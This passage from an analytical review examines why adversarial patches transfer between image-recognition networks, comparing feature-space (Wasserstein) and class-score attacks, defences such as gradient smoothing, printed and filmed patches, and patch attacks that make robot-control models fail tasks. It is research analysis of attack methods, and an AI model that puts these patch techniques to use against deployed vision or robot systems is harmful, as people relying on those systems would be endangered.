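| EfficientNet (other sizes) | 29.88% | 32.00% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.22% | 2.27% |
| DeiT | 8.91% | 7.80% |
| Swin | 4.30% | 3.79% |

GAP did better on the older convolutional networks than on the other EfficientNets. A patch closely fitted to the weights of EfficientNet-B0 should not do that, so a loss based on class scores evidently doesn't have to produce such a patch. TTP, whose loss also uses class scores here, came close with 13.77%. LaVAN reached only 5.30% from the same source, although it differs from GAP mainly in pushing down the score of the original class. On EfficientNet, the choice between GAP and LaVAN, both boundary losses, therefore mattered more than the choice between GAP and the exact Wasserstein loss.

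The older convolutional networks also produced results that the explanation doesn't easily account for. When they were the source models, the success rate was 10.22% for GAP, 11.90% for the exact Wasserstein patch, 7.60% for the sliced Wasserstein patch and 4.37% for L2, so two of the three feature-space patches transferred worse than GAP. GAP's success fell from 36.6% on other older networks to 3.05% on Swin, and the exact Wasserstein patch's fell similarly, from 39.7% to 3.16%. The Wasserstein loss contains no class scores, so overfitting to the source model's decision boundary can't be the main reason for this fall. Both patches may have fitted features that older encoders share and Swin lacks, or Swin may be harder to fool.

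Training also affects transfer. GAP fell from 36.6% on the older networks, which include a ResNet-50, to 9.6% on the two ResNet-50s with newer training, and the exact Wasserstein patch fell from 39.7% to 13.0%. Much of the difference between families can therefore appear between networks with the same or very similar layers. Labarbarie and colleagues suggest that newer training recipes, which alter the training images in more varied ways, make networks less sensitive to salient patches.

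These networks with newer training were also poor sources for every method. The exact Wasserstein patch did best at 7.77%, with GAP close behind at 6.26%. So a modern training recipe in the source does not by itself produce the large gap between GAP and the Wasserstein patches seen on Swin.

The standard deviations in the paper measure the spread across target families, not the variation between repeated runs, so they don't show whether small differences are due to chance. Labarbarie and colleagues also remade the sliced Wasserstein patches with between 500 and 50,000 random directions, which gives a rough guide. The means ranged from 8.6% to 11.8% with ConvNeXt as the source, from 6.3% to 8.0% with the newer-trained ResNets, and from 21.4% to 22.6% with Swin. They didn't improve steadily with more directions, so much of this variation is probably chance. Gaps of one or two points, such as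 the one between GAP and the exact Wasserstein patch on the older networks, therefore mean little, but the gap on Swin is far too large to dismiss as chance.

### Adversarially trained sources

The results that are hardest for the overfitting explanation to account for are in an appendix. Labarbarie and colleagues made patches on the two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-Small, and tested them on all seven families. GAP had the highest mean, 19.98%, and the exact Wasserstein patch had a mean of 19.35%. Those means include the adversarially trained targets, so they aren't comparable with the earlier table. The averages below separate those targets from the others.

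| Patch made on an adversarially trained network | Mean over the six ordinary families | Adversarially trained family |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| Exact Wasserstein | 16.1% | 39.0% |
| LaVAN | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| TTP | 14.0% | 35.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 8.8% | 21.6% |
| M3D | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Casper et al. | 3.2% | 13.9% |
| L2 | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| TnT | 1.8% | 8.0% |

On the six ordinary families, GAP's mean rose from 2.1% with Swin sources to 16.7% with adversarially trained sources, and LaVAN's rose from 2.6% to 14.9%. Each attack used the same loss with both kinds of source. The mean for L2, a feature-space attack, fell from 9.3% to 2.8%. If overfitting followed directly from using class scores, changing the source should not have reversed the ranking of these methods.

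If the appendix, like the main experiment, never tests a patch on its own source, each figure in the last column measures transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer or the reverse. GAP would then have transferred between two very different designs with a targeted success rate of 39.2%. This may be because adversarial training makes a network less responsive to faint patterns, so the optimiser has to use coarser ones that other networks also respond to. The experiment can't confirm this, because it doesn't isolate what the patches contain.

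Patches made on ordinary networks transferred poorly to adversarially trained ones. The exact Wasserstein patch made on Swin lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy from 65.4% to 57.7%, but they predicted the target class on only 0.72% of images. DeiT was the best ordinary source for inducing the target class, at 5.08%. For critical uses, Labarbarie and colleagues recommend either ConvNeXt or an adversarially trained network combined with a defence, and advise against Swin. Their advice on adversarial training assumes that the attacker's source model was not adversarially trained.

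### If the attacker can choose the source

Attackers can usually download whichever public network works best, so comparing all the methods on Swin understates what GAP can do. With the best source for each method among the six ordinary families, GAP reaches 15.46% and TTP 13.77% (both from EfficientNet), L2 reaches 13.60% (from DeiT), and exact and sliced Wasserstein reach 21.14% and 22.56% (both from Swin). The gap between GAP and the Wasserstein patches shrinks from tenfold on Swin to a factor of about 1.4.

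The means don't show how evenly the patches transfer across families. The mean for GAP patches from EfficientNet comes mostly from older convolutional networks and other EfficientNets, and these patches reached the target class only 2.22% of the time on ConvNeXt. Exact Wasserstein patches from Swin succeeded at least 8.09% of the time on every ordinary family, with 20.6% on older convolutional networks, 17.7% on ConvNeXt and 13.6% on DeiT. This steadier success is more useful to an attacker who doesn't know the target's design. Only patches from Swin had this advantage; exact Wasserstein patches from EfficientNet were weak on the same families as GAP patches.

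Labarbarie and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that their patches are the only ones to influence several transformers and convolutional networks at once. Whether this is true depends on what counts as influence. L2 patches made on DeiT-Small had rates of 17.9% on the older convolutional networks, 8.2% on EfficientNet, 32.8% on other DeiTs and 8.1% on Swin. Those rates are lower and less even than the best Wasserstein results, but far above the rate for a pasted photograph.

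Labarbarie and colleagues also optimised patches against several source networks at once. They started with ResNet-50 and added ResNet-34, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 one at a time. Even with all four networks, the patches did not transfer much better to ConvNeXt or Swin, and L2 became unstable as the set grew. The paper reports these results only as plotted curves, and all four networks come from the older convolutional family.

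Training a patch on several networks should reduce overfitting to any one network's weights, which is why Brown and colleagues used four for their toaster patch. It failed here, which suggests that such overfitting isn't the only reason patches transfer poorly from older networks to Swin. The patches may have overfitted the older family as a whole. Training on an ensemble containing an EfficientNet, a DeiT and a Swin would have tested that, but the paper doesn't include one.

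### Smoothing, printing and filming

The remaining tests used patches made on Swin, which is the best source model for the Wasserstein patches and one of the worst for GAP. These tests therefore strongly favour the Wasserstein loss.

One test put a defence in front of the target model. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, had noticed that LaVAN and GAP patches contain unusually sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Their defence measures the sharpness g at each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, looks for small blocks where the average is high, and multiplies the pixels in those blocks by

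1 − λg

with λg capped at 1. With λ = 1.5, a pixel with a sharpness of 0.4 keeps 40% of its brightness. With λ = 2.3 it keeps 8%. In the original tests on Inception-v3, a LaVAN patch covering 2% of the image reduced accuracy to 11.0%, and the defence restored it to 67.7% at the milder setting and 70.9% at the stronger one. The cost was a fall in clean accuracy from 75.6% to 72.7% or 71.1%.

Labarbarie and colleagues call this smoothing defence one of the strongest against patches, but it is strong only against attacks that don't account for it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) included the smoothing step when they optimised their attack, and accuracy under the defence fell from 71–78%, depending on patch size, to 3–14%. None of the 2024 patches was optimised against the smoothing, so the test measures whether they happen to survive it.

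In another test, Labarbarie and colleagues printed and scanned patches for the class "bird house" and pasted the scans into digital images. They also filmed patches while moving them around a banana, a cup and a keyboard. The table gives the mean targeted success rates in per cent. The digital test on nine classes used smoothing at λ = 1.5.

| Patch made on Swin | Nine classes, digital | Nine classes, smoothed | Bird house, digital | Bird house, scanned | Bird house, scanned and smoothed | Filmed |
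|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 2.12 | 1.03 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.92 | below 2 |
| LaVAN | 2.58 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 1.05 | 0.88 | below 2 |
| TnT | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.37 | below 2 |
| Casper et al. | 0.67 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.39 | below 2 |
| TTP | 1.83 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.52 | below 2 |
| M3D | 1.69 | 0.85 | 1.84 | 1.08 | 0.68 | below 2 |
| L2 | 9.30 | 6.56 | 8.65 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 9.3 |
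| Wasserstein, exact | 21.14 | 16.39 | 20.04 | 12.59 | 12.41 | 29.3 |
| Wasserstein, sliced | 22.56 | 14.75 | 19.00 | 12.41 | 12.11 | 23.4 |

Smoothing removed about a quarter of the exact Wasserstein patch's success and about half of GAP's, but GAP's success was already so low that its drop is hard to interpret. At λ = 2.3, the exact Wasserstein patch still reached 11.86%, while GAP reached 0.72%. All the methods were trained with the same total variation penalty, which discourages the sharp detail that the defence detects, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why the Wasserstein patches remained effective.

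Printing and scanning the exact Wasserstein patch reduced its success by more than a third, and smoothing the scanned version made almost no further difference. This may be because printing and scanning had already blurred much of the detail that the smoothing defence would suppress.

In the filmed test, only the three feature-space patches exceeded 2%. Labarbarie and colleagues call these experiments qualitative, which seems right because they used three objects and successive video frames are nearly identical. A more detailed test placed a bird-house patch beside a cup and averaged the results over video frames and all the networks. The exact Wasserstein patch reached the target class 14.8% of the time when upright and about 7% when turned 45 degrees either way, well beyond the ten degrees of rotation used in training. The L2 patch's rate fell from 5.7% to below 1% with the same rotation.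 Dimmer light reduced the exact Wasserstein patch's rate only to 12.6%.

These figures are good evidence that a printed feature-space patch can work on networks its maker has not used. They are weaker evidence that a printed boundary patch can't, because the comparison did not include printed GAP patches from EfficientNet or an adversarially trained network. In the digital tests, those patches had transferred far better than the ones from Swin.

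An independent replication would help with several of these uncertainties. Jawhar and Rahmoune describe an unfinished attempt in a student blog post, *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch Attacks*. They lacked the computing power for ImageNet, so they switched to the much smaller CIFAR-10. They also had to write their own function for extracting features from the target models because the released code didn't include one. They had not yet made or tested any patches, so the post provides no evidence for or against the published rates.

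## Do studies with other attacks and tasks find the same?

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 test other kinds of attacks or other tasks, and they only partly support the overfitting explanation. None repeats the 2024 comparison with its patches and ImageNet networks. Five of the six measure only whether the target model makes a mistake, not whether it predicts a class the attacker chose from many.

### Faint perturbations

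*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of adding faint, untargeted perturbations to the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Three of the attacks (MFAA, P2FA and BFA) work on the source model's hidden features. GI-FGSM and ANDA use the model's class scores and change how the optimiser takes its steps.

Like TnT, their own method, LTA, changes a latent code instead of pixels. It encodes the photograph with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, adjusts the code for 150 steps and decodes the result. Its loss is the source model's cross-entropy for the correct class, so LTA is a boundary attack despite its name.

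The table gives the percentage of images that each attack made a network misclassify. Each of the last two columns is an average of the paper's figures for four networks.

| Attack made on ResNet-50 | Loss uses | ResNet-50 (source) | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | Class scores | 100.0 | 62.9 | 29.6 |
| ANDA | Class scores | 99.9 | 81.2 | 60.7 |
| MFAA | Hidden features | 95.3 | 81.4 | 45.5 |
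| P2FA | Hidden features | 100.0 | 94.5 | 68.1 |
| BFA | Hidden features | 98.1 | 91.6 | 72.8 |
| LTA | Class scores | 100.0 | 90.9 | 86.5 |

LTA is the main exception to results that otherwise mostly favour the overfitting explanation. GI-FGSM fools its source every time but the transformers less than a third of the time, and the two best older attacks use hidden features. LTA uses class scores, yet it beats both of them on transformers by a wide margin. ANDA also uses class scores and does much better on transformers than MFAA. LTA's lead is larger still with VGG-16 as the source, where it fooled the transformers 97.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for BFA, 50.2% for ANDA and 46.0% for P2FA.

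Shaar and colleagues think LTA transfers well because the decoder turns small changes in the code into smooth, coarse patterns that affect networks of different designs in similar ways. They suggest that many older attacks overfit to the way convolutional networks build features. If they are right, a feature-space loss can overfit too, and limiting which perturbations the optimiser can produce may matter more than where the attacker computes the loss.

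The conditions weren't quite equal. LTA penalises changes of more than 16 brightness levels but doesn't forbid them, so some pixels may exceed the limit. It also averages its loss over four random resizings and crops at every step, and random resizing alone more than doubled transfer in the experiments by Xie and colleagues. Some of LTA's advantage may come from the resizing and cropping rather than the autoencoder.

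### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made patches for these models with a method called UPA-RFAS. The patch covers about 5% of the image, and the main term of the training loss pushes the features of the patched image away from those of the clean one. Two other terms draw the model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble words such as "put" or "left" instead of the actual instruction. During training, the method also adds faint noise to each image to counteract the patch. This imitates an adversarially trained source model, which would take too much compute to train.

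The baselines come from an earlier paper and compute their losses from the robot's actions, which are the counterpart of class scores here. The table uses the version of UADA that pushes the actions away from the correct ones in three directions of movement at once. Lu and colleagues made every patch on a version of OpenVLA trained either in a simulator or on footage of real robots. The first two kinds of target model are OpenVLA-OFT networks, which start from OpenVLA but use a better fine-tuning recipe. The third, π0, has a different architecture and training data. All the tests in the table ran in the simulator. Lu and colleagues also tried UPA-RFAS on a physical robot, where it made the robot fail every attempt at three tasks. The figures are the percentage of tasks the robot completed, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

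| Model under attack | No patch | UADA, simulator source | UPA-RFAS, simulator source | UADA, real-robot source | UPA-RFAS, real-robot source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.25 | 41.25 | 5.75 | 65.0 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group of tasks | 97.0 | 61.25 | 43.5 | 84.5 | 61.5 |
| π0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 83.5 |

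UADA is at least as strong as UPA-RFAS on OpenVLA and clearly weaker on both kinds of OpenVLA-OFT, as we would expect from overfitting. The OpenVLA row probably mixes the source models with closely related ones, although the paper describes it as a white-box test. Only one of the row's four task groups matches the data used for the simulator patches, and none matches the data used for the other patches.

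The advantage nearly disappears on π0, the only target from outside the OpenVLA family. π0 completed 88.5% of its tasks with the best action-based patch from the simulator, only 2.5 points more than with UPA-RFAS. With one baseline patch from the real-robot source, it succeeded slightly more often than with no patch. Each transfer figure rests on 400 trials, so differences of two or three points can easily be due to chance.

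Results by task group suggest that an attack with an action-based loss can transfer well when the source and target share training data. The simulator source was trained on the "long" group, whose tasks have many steps. UADA cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT network fine-tuned on the same group to 4%, and UPA-RFAS cut it to 3%. The network fine-tuned on the "object" group still succeeded 90% of the time under UADA and 43% under UPA-RFAS. Long tasks give a robot more chances to fail, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the "long" network still succeeded 90% of the time against the UADA patch from the real-robot source.

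Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the UPA-RFAS loss one at a time. With the patch from the real-robot source, the separately tuned OpenVLA-OFT networks completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack and 85.75% when the loss no longer pushed the features away from their clean values. Removing the attention term, the word term or the faint noise changed the result by no more than two points. Moving the features therefore accounts for nearly all of the patch's advantage. But they didn't replace the feature loss with an action loss inside the same method, which would have been the most direct test.

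### A bound on the target's features

The UPA-RFAS paper includes a short argument for why moving one network's features should move another's. Write f(x) for the source model's features and g(x) for the target model's, and suppose that a matrix M converts one into the other with an error e(x):

g(x) = f(x)M + e(x)

Adding a patch shifts the source features by Δf and the target features by Δg. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the equation for the patched image gives Δg = Δf M + Δe. If the error never changes by more than ε, the triangle inequality implies that

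‖Δg‖ ≥ σ ‖Δf‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which M stretches any direction. A large enough shift on the source must therefore cause some shift on the target, provided that σ isn't close to zero.

To support the assumption, Lu and colleagues report that a linear map from source features explained about 65% of the variation in target features, and that the directions on which the networks agreed best were almost perfectly correlated. This overlap is substantial, but it leaves about a third of the variation in the error term. The bound is useless if M maps even one direction to zero, because σ is then zero. It also depends only on the size of the source shift, not on the loss that produced it, so a boundary attack that moved the source features equally far would have the same guarantee. Because the bound doesn't restrict the direction of Δg, it can't show that a patch will produce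 a chosen class on the target.

### The same shift in every scene

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines direction across scenes, not across encoders. It tests an attack on world action models, which learn to predict how a scene will change as a robot acts. Several of these models reuse a public image encoder. The attacker optimises a patch on six frames from a single task to maximise the average absolute difference between the encoder's outputs with and without the patch. The loss uses no action or class scores.

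The patch covered about 6.5% of the input. On 40 simulated tasks, it cut the success rate of the model FastWAM from 97.65% to zero, while a random patch in the same place left it at 81.45%. The same patch left two versions of another model, DreamWAM, with success rates of 1.45% and 1.00%. A second patch, made for a different set of tasks, reduced a third model, Motus, to 10.60%, while a random patch left it at 82.40%.

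To find out why six frames were enough, Lu, Jiang and colleagues averaged the shift in the encoder's output over 12 moments from the source task and compared that average with the shift at 36 moments from other tasks. They left out the area under the patch and measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts have the same direction.

| | Optimised patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
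| Cosine similarity with the average shift | 0.981 | 0.716 |
| Part of the shift that differs from the average | 0.206 | 0.809 |

The patch adds nearly the same vector to the features of every scene. This agreement doesn't simply come from scenes that look alike, because the clean outputs for different tasks had a similarity of only 0.371. Most of the patch's effect reaches parts of the image far from the patch. Before the encoder's attention layer, less than 1% of the change (by squared size) lay outside the patch area, and after it about 71% did. With a random patch, the share stayed below 1%.

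These measurements bear on Labarbarie and colleagues' doubt about the L2 patch, which has to move many scenes to one point. Adding the same vector to different starting points leaves them as far apart as before. Such a shift is enough to disrupt a robot, but a patch meant to produce a chosen class must also bring each scene close to that class.

In all the successful tests, the target model used the encoder that the attacker had optimised on, so these tests are closer to attacks on a public encoder with a private head than to transfer between architecture families. In the paper's one test with a different encoder, the feature-space loss gave no advantage. UPA-RFAS and UADA patches made on vision-language-action models were applied unchanged to FastWAM, which completed 76.55% and 75.85% of its tasks, compared with 81.45% under a random patch. Neither attack had much effect. This is a single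 target model of a very different type, but the result agrees with the small effects on π0.

The TAPDreamer patch also depended heavily on its position. Moving it from the upper left corner of the camera view to any other corner restored FastWAM's success to between 93.5% and 95%, while a new patch optimised for any of those corners reduced success to zero. The original patch had appeared in only one place during training, so it overfitted to that position even though its loss should reduce overfitting to a decision boundary. LaVAN's single-position patches failed in much the same way.

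### A second kind of source model

Researchers can also improve transfer without changing where they compute the main loss. In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked models that segment street scenes into road, cars, poles and so on. They first trained a patch on SegFormer, a transformer, using the cross-entropy of its pixel labels. They then continued training it on SegFormer and a convolutional network, PIDNet-S, together. Because the two networks' gradients often point in different directions, they added a loss term that favours patches for which the gradients agree.

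The baseline was a patch that Shekhar and colleagues made in 2025 using only PIDNet-S. The figures below are the average percentage overlap between the predicted and correct regions, so a lower figure again means a stronger attack.

| Network | Random patch | Patch made on PIDNet-S | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S (source for both) | 86.5 | 77.9 | 73.0 |
| PIDNet-M | 86.2 | 86.2 | 73.9 |
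| PIDNet-L | 90.0 | 89.8 | 75.3 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 64.1 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| SegFormer (source for OmniPatch) | 74.3 | not tested | 67.8 |

The older patch lowered the overlap by more than eight points on PIDNet-S but had almost no effect on PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L, larger versions of the same network. GAP patches made on one Swin network transferred nearly as poorly to other Swin networks. This is perhaps the clearest independent example of a patch that fits one model's weights rather than its architecture.

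OmniPatch worked about as well on PIDNet-M and PIDNet-L as on its source, but had a smaller effect on the two BiSeNets. It still relied mainly on class scores, so adding a source model of a different type may have prevented much of the overfitting. Labarbarie and colleagues gained little from adding sources, but all their sources were older convolutional networks.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the second source model, because Aggarwal and colleagues changed several things at once. They also placed the patch where SegFormer was least certain, and added loss terms that drew SegFormer's attention to the patch and broke up the edges of the predicted regions. All four held-out networks were convolutional, so the results show transfer from a mixed pair of source models to convolutional networks, but not to a transformer that the attacker hadn't used.

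### The shape of the patch

*CAAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks that identify people by their palms, found that the shape of a patch can matter as much as its loss. The study used a thin cross because these networks rely on long lines and creases. A cross made of two bars, each 40 pixels long and 10 wide, contains 700 pixels but reaches much further across the palm than the 729-pixel square it was compared with.

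They trained each patch on six networks and tested it on a seventh. The square and cross patches used the same loss, which combines the class scores with a smaller term based on the features of a separate network. The baseline was a simpler patch made with ordinary gradient steps. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent.

| Held-out network | Baseline patch | Square | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
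| CCNet | 0.17 | 7.95 | 79.25 |
| CompNet | 12.22 | 60.98 | 98.71 |
| CO3Net | 13.61 | 72.49 | 96.70 |
| VGG-16 | 87.05 | 99.18 | 89.50 |

On CCNet, changing the shape raised the success rate tenfold. The loss was the same for both shapes, so it can't explain the increase. The first three networks were designed for palmprints, and a wide cross probably interrupts more of the lines that they all use. The square worked better on VGG-16, a general-purpose network, and the two shapes were within two points of each other on the other three general-purpose networks. So the best shape depends on which features the target network uses, and an attacker may know these from the task without knowing the network.

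The feature term contributed much less than the shape or fitting the patch to each palm. In white-box tests, adding the feature term alone changed the success rate by less than two percentage points on each of three networks. It helped more once the method also adjusted the patch's position and brightness and simulated camera noise, raising success on CompNet from 84.5% to 99.8%. Liu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on held-out networks, so the feature term's effect on transfer is unknown.

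### Why success rates from different studies don't compare

At face value, one set of results contradicts the idea that patches transfer poorly between designs. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, adapted a patch method from convolutional object detectors and tested it on four vision transformers they had fine-tuned to distinguish pictures of people from other pictures. The patches hid the person in 40.04% to 99.97% of cases, depending on the transformer. The paper presents these results as transfer from convolutional networks.

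It is unclear how much of it was transfer. The introduction describes patches made on YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, but the methods section describes a loss based on the classifier's probability for "person", and the results list a separate number of optimisation steps for each transformer. If the team optimised each patch on the transformer it then attacked, it reused the method on a new architecture but did not transfer the patches. The clearest example of transfer is a single picture, in which a patch made for one transformer lowered another's probability for "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

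Patch size matters here too, because a large patch can hide much of a person whatever its pattern. Cools and colleagues resized the patches to between 30% and 60% of the image during testing, far more than the 10% to 16% in the 2024 comparison. The success rate also includes people the network would have missed without a patch. One of the four transformers, based on DINOv3, found only about 69% of people in clean images after fine-tuning, although another table in the paper lists its clean accuracy as 94.2%.

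Even a clean transfer test with two classes would be hard to compare with one on ImageNet, because success rates depend on the number of classes. If a patch made a two-class network choose a class at random, targeted and untargeted attacks would both succeed 50% of the time, since there is only one wrong class. With 1,000 classes, the same patch would give an untargeted attack 99.9% success and a targeted attack 0.1%.

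Two-class and 1,000-class tasks also differ in their geometry. A two-class head has one boundary, so any shift that crosses it reaches the other class. An attack that targets one class among 1,000 must move the features to the right side of 999 boundaries at once. Differences between two networks' boundaries are therefore much more likely to make the targeted attack fail to transfer.

There is no standard way to convert an untargeted success rate into a targeted one. Liu and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each kind of attack and tested both on the same palmprint images. On VGG-16, cross-shaped patches caused an error 97.45% of the time but produced the chosen identity only 1.83% of the time. On CompNet, the targeted patch was more successful than the untargeted one, at 99.65% against 92.98%. These are all white-box results, so poor transfer doesn't explain the gap on VGG-16. A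 low targeted rate on a new network may also mean only that it is hard to make that network output a chosen class.

Some studies also count success over several attempts, which can raise the success rate. In tests with printed patches, Liu and colleagues took 20 photographs per person and counted an attack as successful if at least one photograph fooled the network. If each photograph had an independent 5% chance of fooling it, the success rate would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The robot studies have a similar problem, since a few bad movements among many good ones can make a robot fail a task.

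Finally, the choice of target networks can determine the result. OmniPatch's four held-out networks come from only two designs, and all but one of the robot models that UPA-RFAS attacked are derived from its source model. ImageNet-Patch, a 2022 dataset of ready-made patches, was tested on a far broader sample of 127 models, but those models are at least four years old. The dataset also contains only boundary patches, so it can serve as a baseline for newer attacks but can't show whether a feature-space loss would have transferred better.

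## Could something other than overfitting explain the poor transfer?

Boundary patches made on Swin and ConvNeXt transferred badly in the 2024 comparison, but that alone doesn't show they overfitted. They might have worked poorly even on their source models. The Wasserstein patches were also made with the help of pictures of the target class, which GAP and LaVAN didn't use. And some source models may produce transferable attacks almost regardless of the loss.

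### Missing white-box rates

A patch may transfer poorly because it never worked, even on the model it was made on. Distinguishing this from overfitting requires the white-box success rate, which Labarbarie and colleagues report only for patches made on several older convolutional networks at once.

Too little training is unlikely to explain the poor transfer after 100,000 steps, but a low loss on the source model doesn't guarantee that a patch works. In an appendix, Labarbarie and colleagues made L2 patches on ResNet-50 for the class "Australian terrier", using the features of three pictures as targets. For one picture, the loss converged, but the patch reached the target class on only 0.1% of images in every family, the same rate as with no patch.

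If weak optimisation explains GAP's failure on ConvNeXt, a GAP patch made on ConvNeXt-Small should fail on ConvNeXt-Small too. On Swin-Tiny, the retrained-head test showed that GAP had at least some white-box success.

### Gradient saturation and the logit loss

Cross-entropy has a known weakness in targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, differentiated the loss with respect to the target logit z_t and got

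∂L_CE / ∂z_t = p_t − 1

where p_t is the target's probability. (M3D comes from a different Zhao.) The slope is −0.5 when the source model gives the target 50%, −0.01 at 99% and −0.001 at 99.9%. The gradient therefore fades soon after the attack has fooled the source model, even if a little more progress would have fooled other models too. Zhao and colleagues proposed to minimise −z_t instead. This is the logit loss, and its slope is always −1.

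They tested both losses with small perturbations on 1,000 images. Every attack combined momentum, a smoothed gradient and random resizing. The table gives targeted success rates (%) for perturbations made on ResNet-50.

| Target model | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 42.6 | 29.3 | 72.5 |
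| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 9.4 |

The logit loss is only slightly ahead after 20 steps but far ahead after 300. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) ran the logit attack five times and averaged 71.8% on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, so the result seems reliable.

More optimisation steps improved targeted transfer with cross-entropy loss too, whereas they had reduced transfer in the untargeted experiments by Xie and colleagues. Random resizing may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues found that resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while transfer remained poor with momentum alone or smoothing alone. The attack apparently needed both protection from overfitting and a loss whose gradient did not vanish.

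These results also weaken some of the earlier evidence for feature-space attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues had found that attacks using class scores alone did far worse than attacks that combined them with hidden features. Zhao and colleagues point out that such studies typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer. They compared their own attacks with a version of FDA that used four hidden layers plus cross-entropy, giving every attack the same number of steps and setting no limit on the size of the change. On DenseNet-121, FDA reached 65.8%, plain cross-entropy 69.3% and the logit loss 84.1%. The comparison is rough because they couldn't rerun FDA, whose code was not public, but the large advantage of hidden features had disappeared.

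The logit loss worked much less well for patches. Its best mean in the 2024 comparison was 7.55%, about half of GAP's best, and the rates behind that mean ranged from 2.22% to 26.55% across target families. Logit patches made on Swin averaged at most 7.55%, so they may have beaten GAP's Swin patches, but they still fell short of the Wasserstein patches.

Judging by the experiments with faint perturbations, the result should have been better. Zhao and colleagues varied how plausible the target class was for the original image. When the target was the source model's second choice, cross-entropy did slightly better than the logit loss, at 89.9% against 83.8%. When it was the least likely of all 1,000 classes, the logit loss did better, at 52.8% against 25.1%. A patch has to produce one class in any scene, and in most scenes that class is implausible.

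Transfer may be poor because the logit loss is badly suited to a universal patch. The loss averages the target logit over many scenes, so an increase counts equally whether or not the patch already works in that scene, whereas cross-entropy gives more weight to scenes where the patch fails.

Saturation also doesn't easily explain the rest of the 2024 results. LaVAN's objective is a difference between two logits, so it doesn't saturate, yet LaVAN patches from Swin and ConvNeXt transferred about as poorly as GAP's. Labarbarie and colleagues also normalised the gradient of the attack loss before combining it with the smoothness gradient, so the attack loss's effect on GAP patches did not weaken as the target's probability rose.

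Even for faint perturbations, the size of the gradient can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues used only the gradient's sign to move each pixel. Its direction may matter more. *S⁴ST* (2024) shows that the cross-entropy gradient at the features vanishes as the source model becomes confident, but even a tiny gradient pushes the features away from the rival classes to which that model assigns the highest probabilities. The logit loss uses only the target class's row of weights. It may transfer better partly because it depends on less of the source model's head, in which case its success would be evidence for overfitting to the head.

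Other researchers have also examined the loss as a possible cause. *Logit Margin Matters* rescales the logits to counter the fading gradient, and *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* proposes a new optimisation scheme to correct problems in three common losses. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) lists another problem, the "restoring effect", which some attacks counter by pushing the image away from its original class. LaVAN already does this, and it did little or no better than GAP on Swin and ConvNeXt.

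### Pictures of the target class

The Wasserstein patches' lead could come from their pictures of the target class and have little to do with where in the network the attacker computes the loss.

Labarbarie and colleagues varied the number of pictures from 1 to 900 and found that attack success rose with the number. They used Swin-Tiny, three classes and five random selections of each size. They call this need for data a practical limitation and suggest that an attacker could use the source model's own training images if they are available.

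When an attacker uses only one picture, success depends heavily on which one. For the Australian terrier patches made on ResNet-50, the three L2 patches had mean success rates of 0.1%, 8.1% and 9.9% on other networks, compared with 9.9% for the exact Wasserstein patch, which uses the whole class. For those made on Swin-Tiny, the L2 patches reached 1.7%, 8.3% and 0.1%, and the Wasserstein patch reached 16.1%. The best single picture therefore did as well as the whole class on ResNet-50, but only about half as well on Swin-Tiny. This difference may be due to chance, because the comparison covers one class with three pictures per network.

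Extra pictures could explain much of the Wasserstein patch's lead over L2, but they can't easily explain L2's lead over GAP. Each L2 patch from Swin aimed at only one picture, yet these patches did more than four times as well as GAP. TTP also uses pictures of the target class, but it did no better than GAP on Swin. TTP isn't an exact control, though, because it differs from the Wasserstein patch in both its distance measure and its use of class scores.

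Results with fainter perturbations support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack, which uses no images of the target class, with the original TTP, which trains a generator on many. With ResNet-50 as the only source, TTP was slightly ahead on DenseNet-121, 79.6% to 75.9%. With four ResNets as sources, the logit attack led 99.4% to 92.9%. When they halved the permitted perturbation, the logit attack led even with one source, 44.5% to 37.5%.

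A boundary attack can evidently transfer well without pictures of its target class. It still uses some information about that class, because the source model learned the row w_target from many such pictures.

### Robust features in the source model

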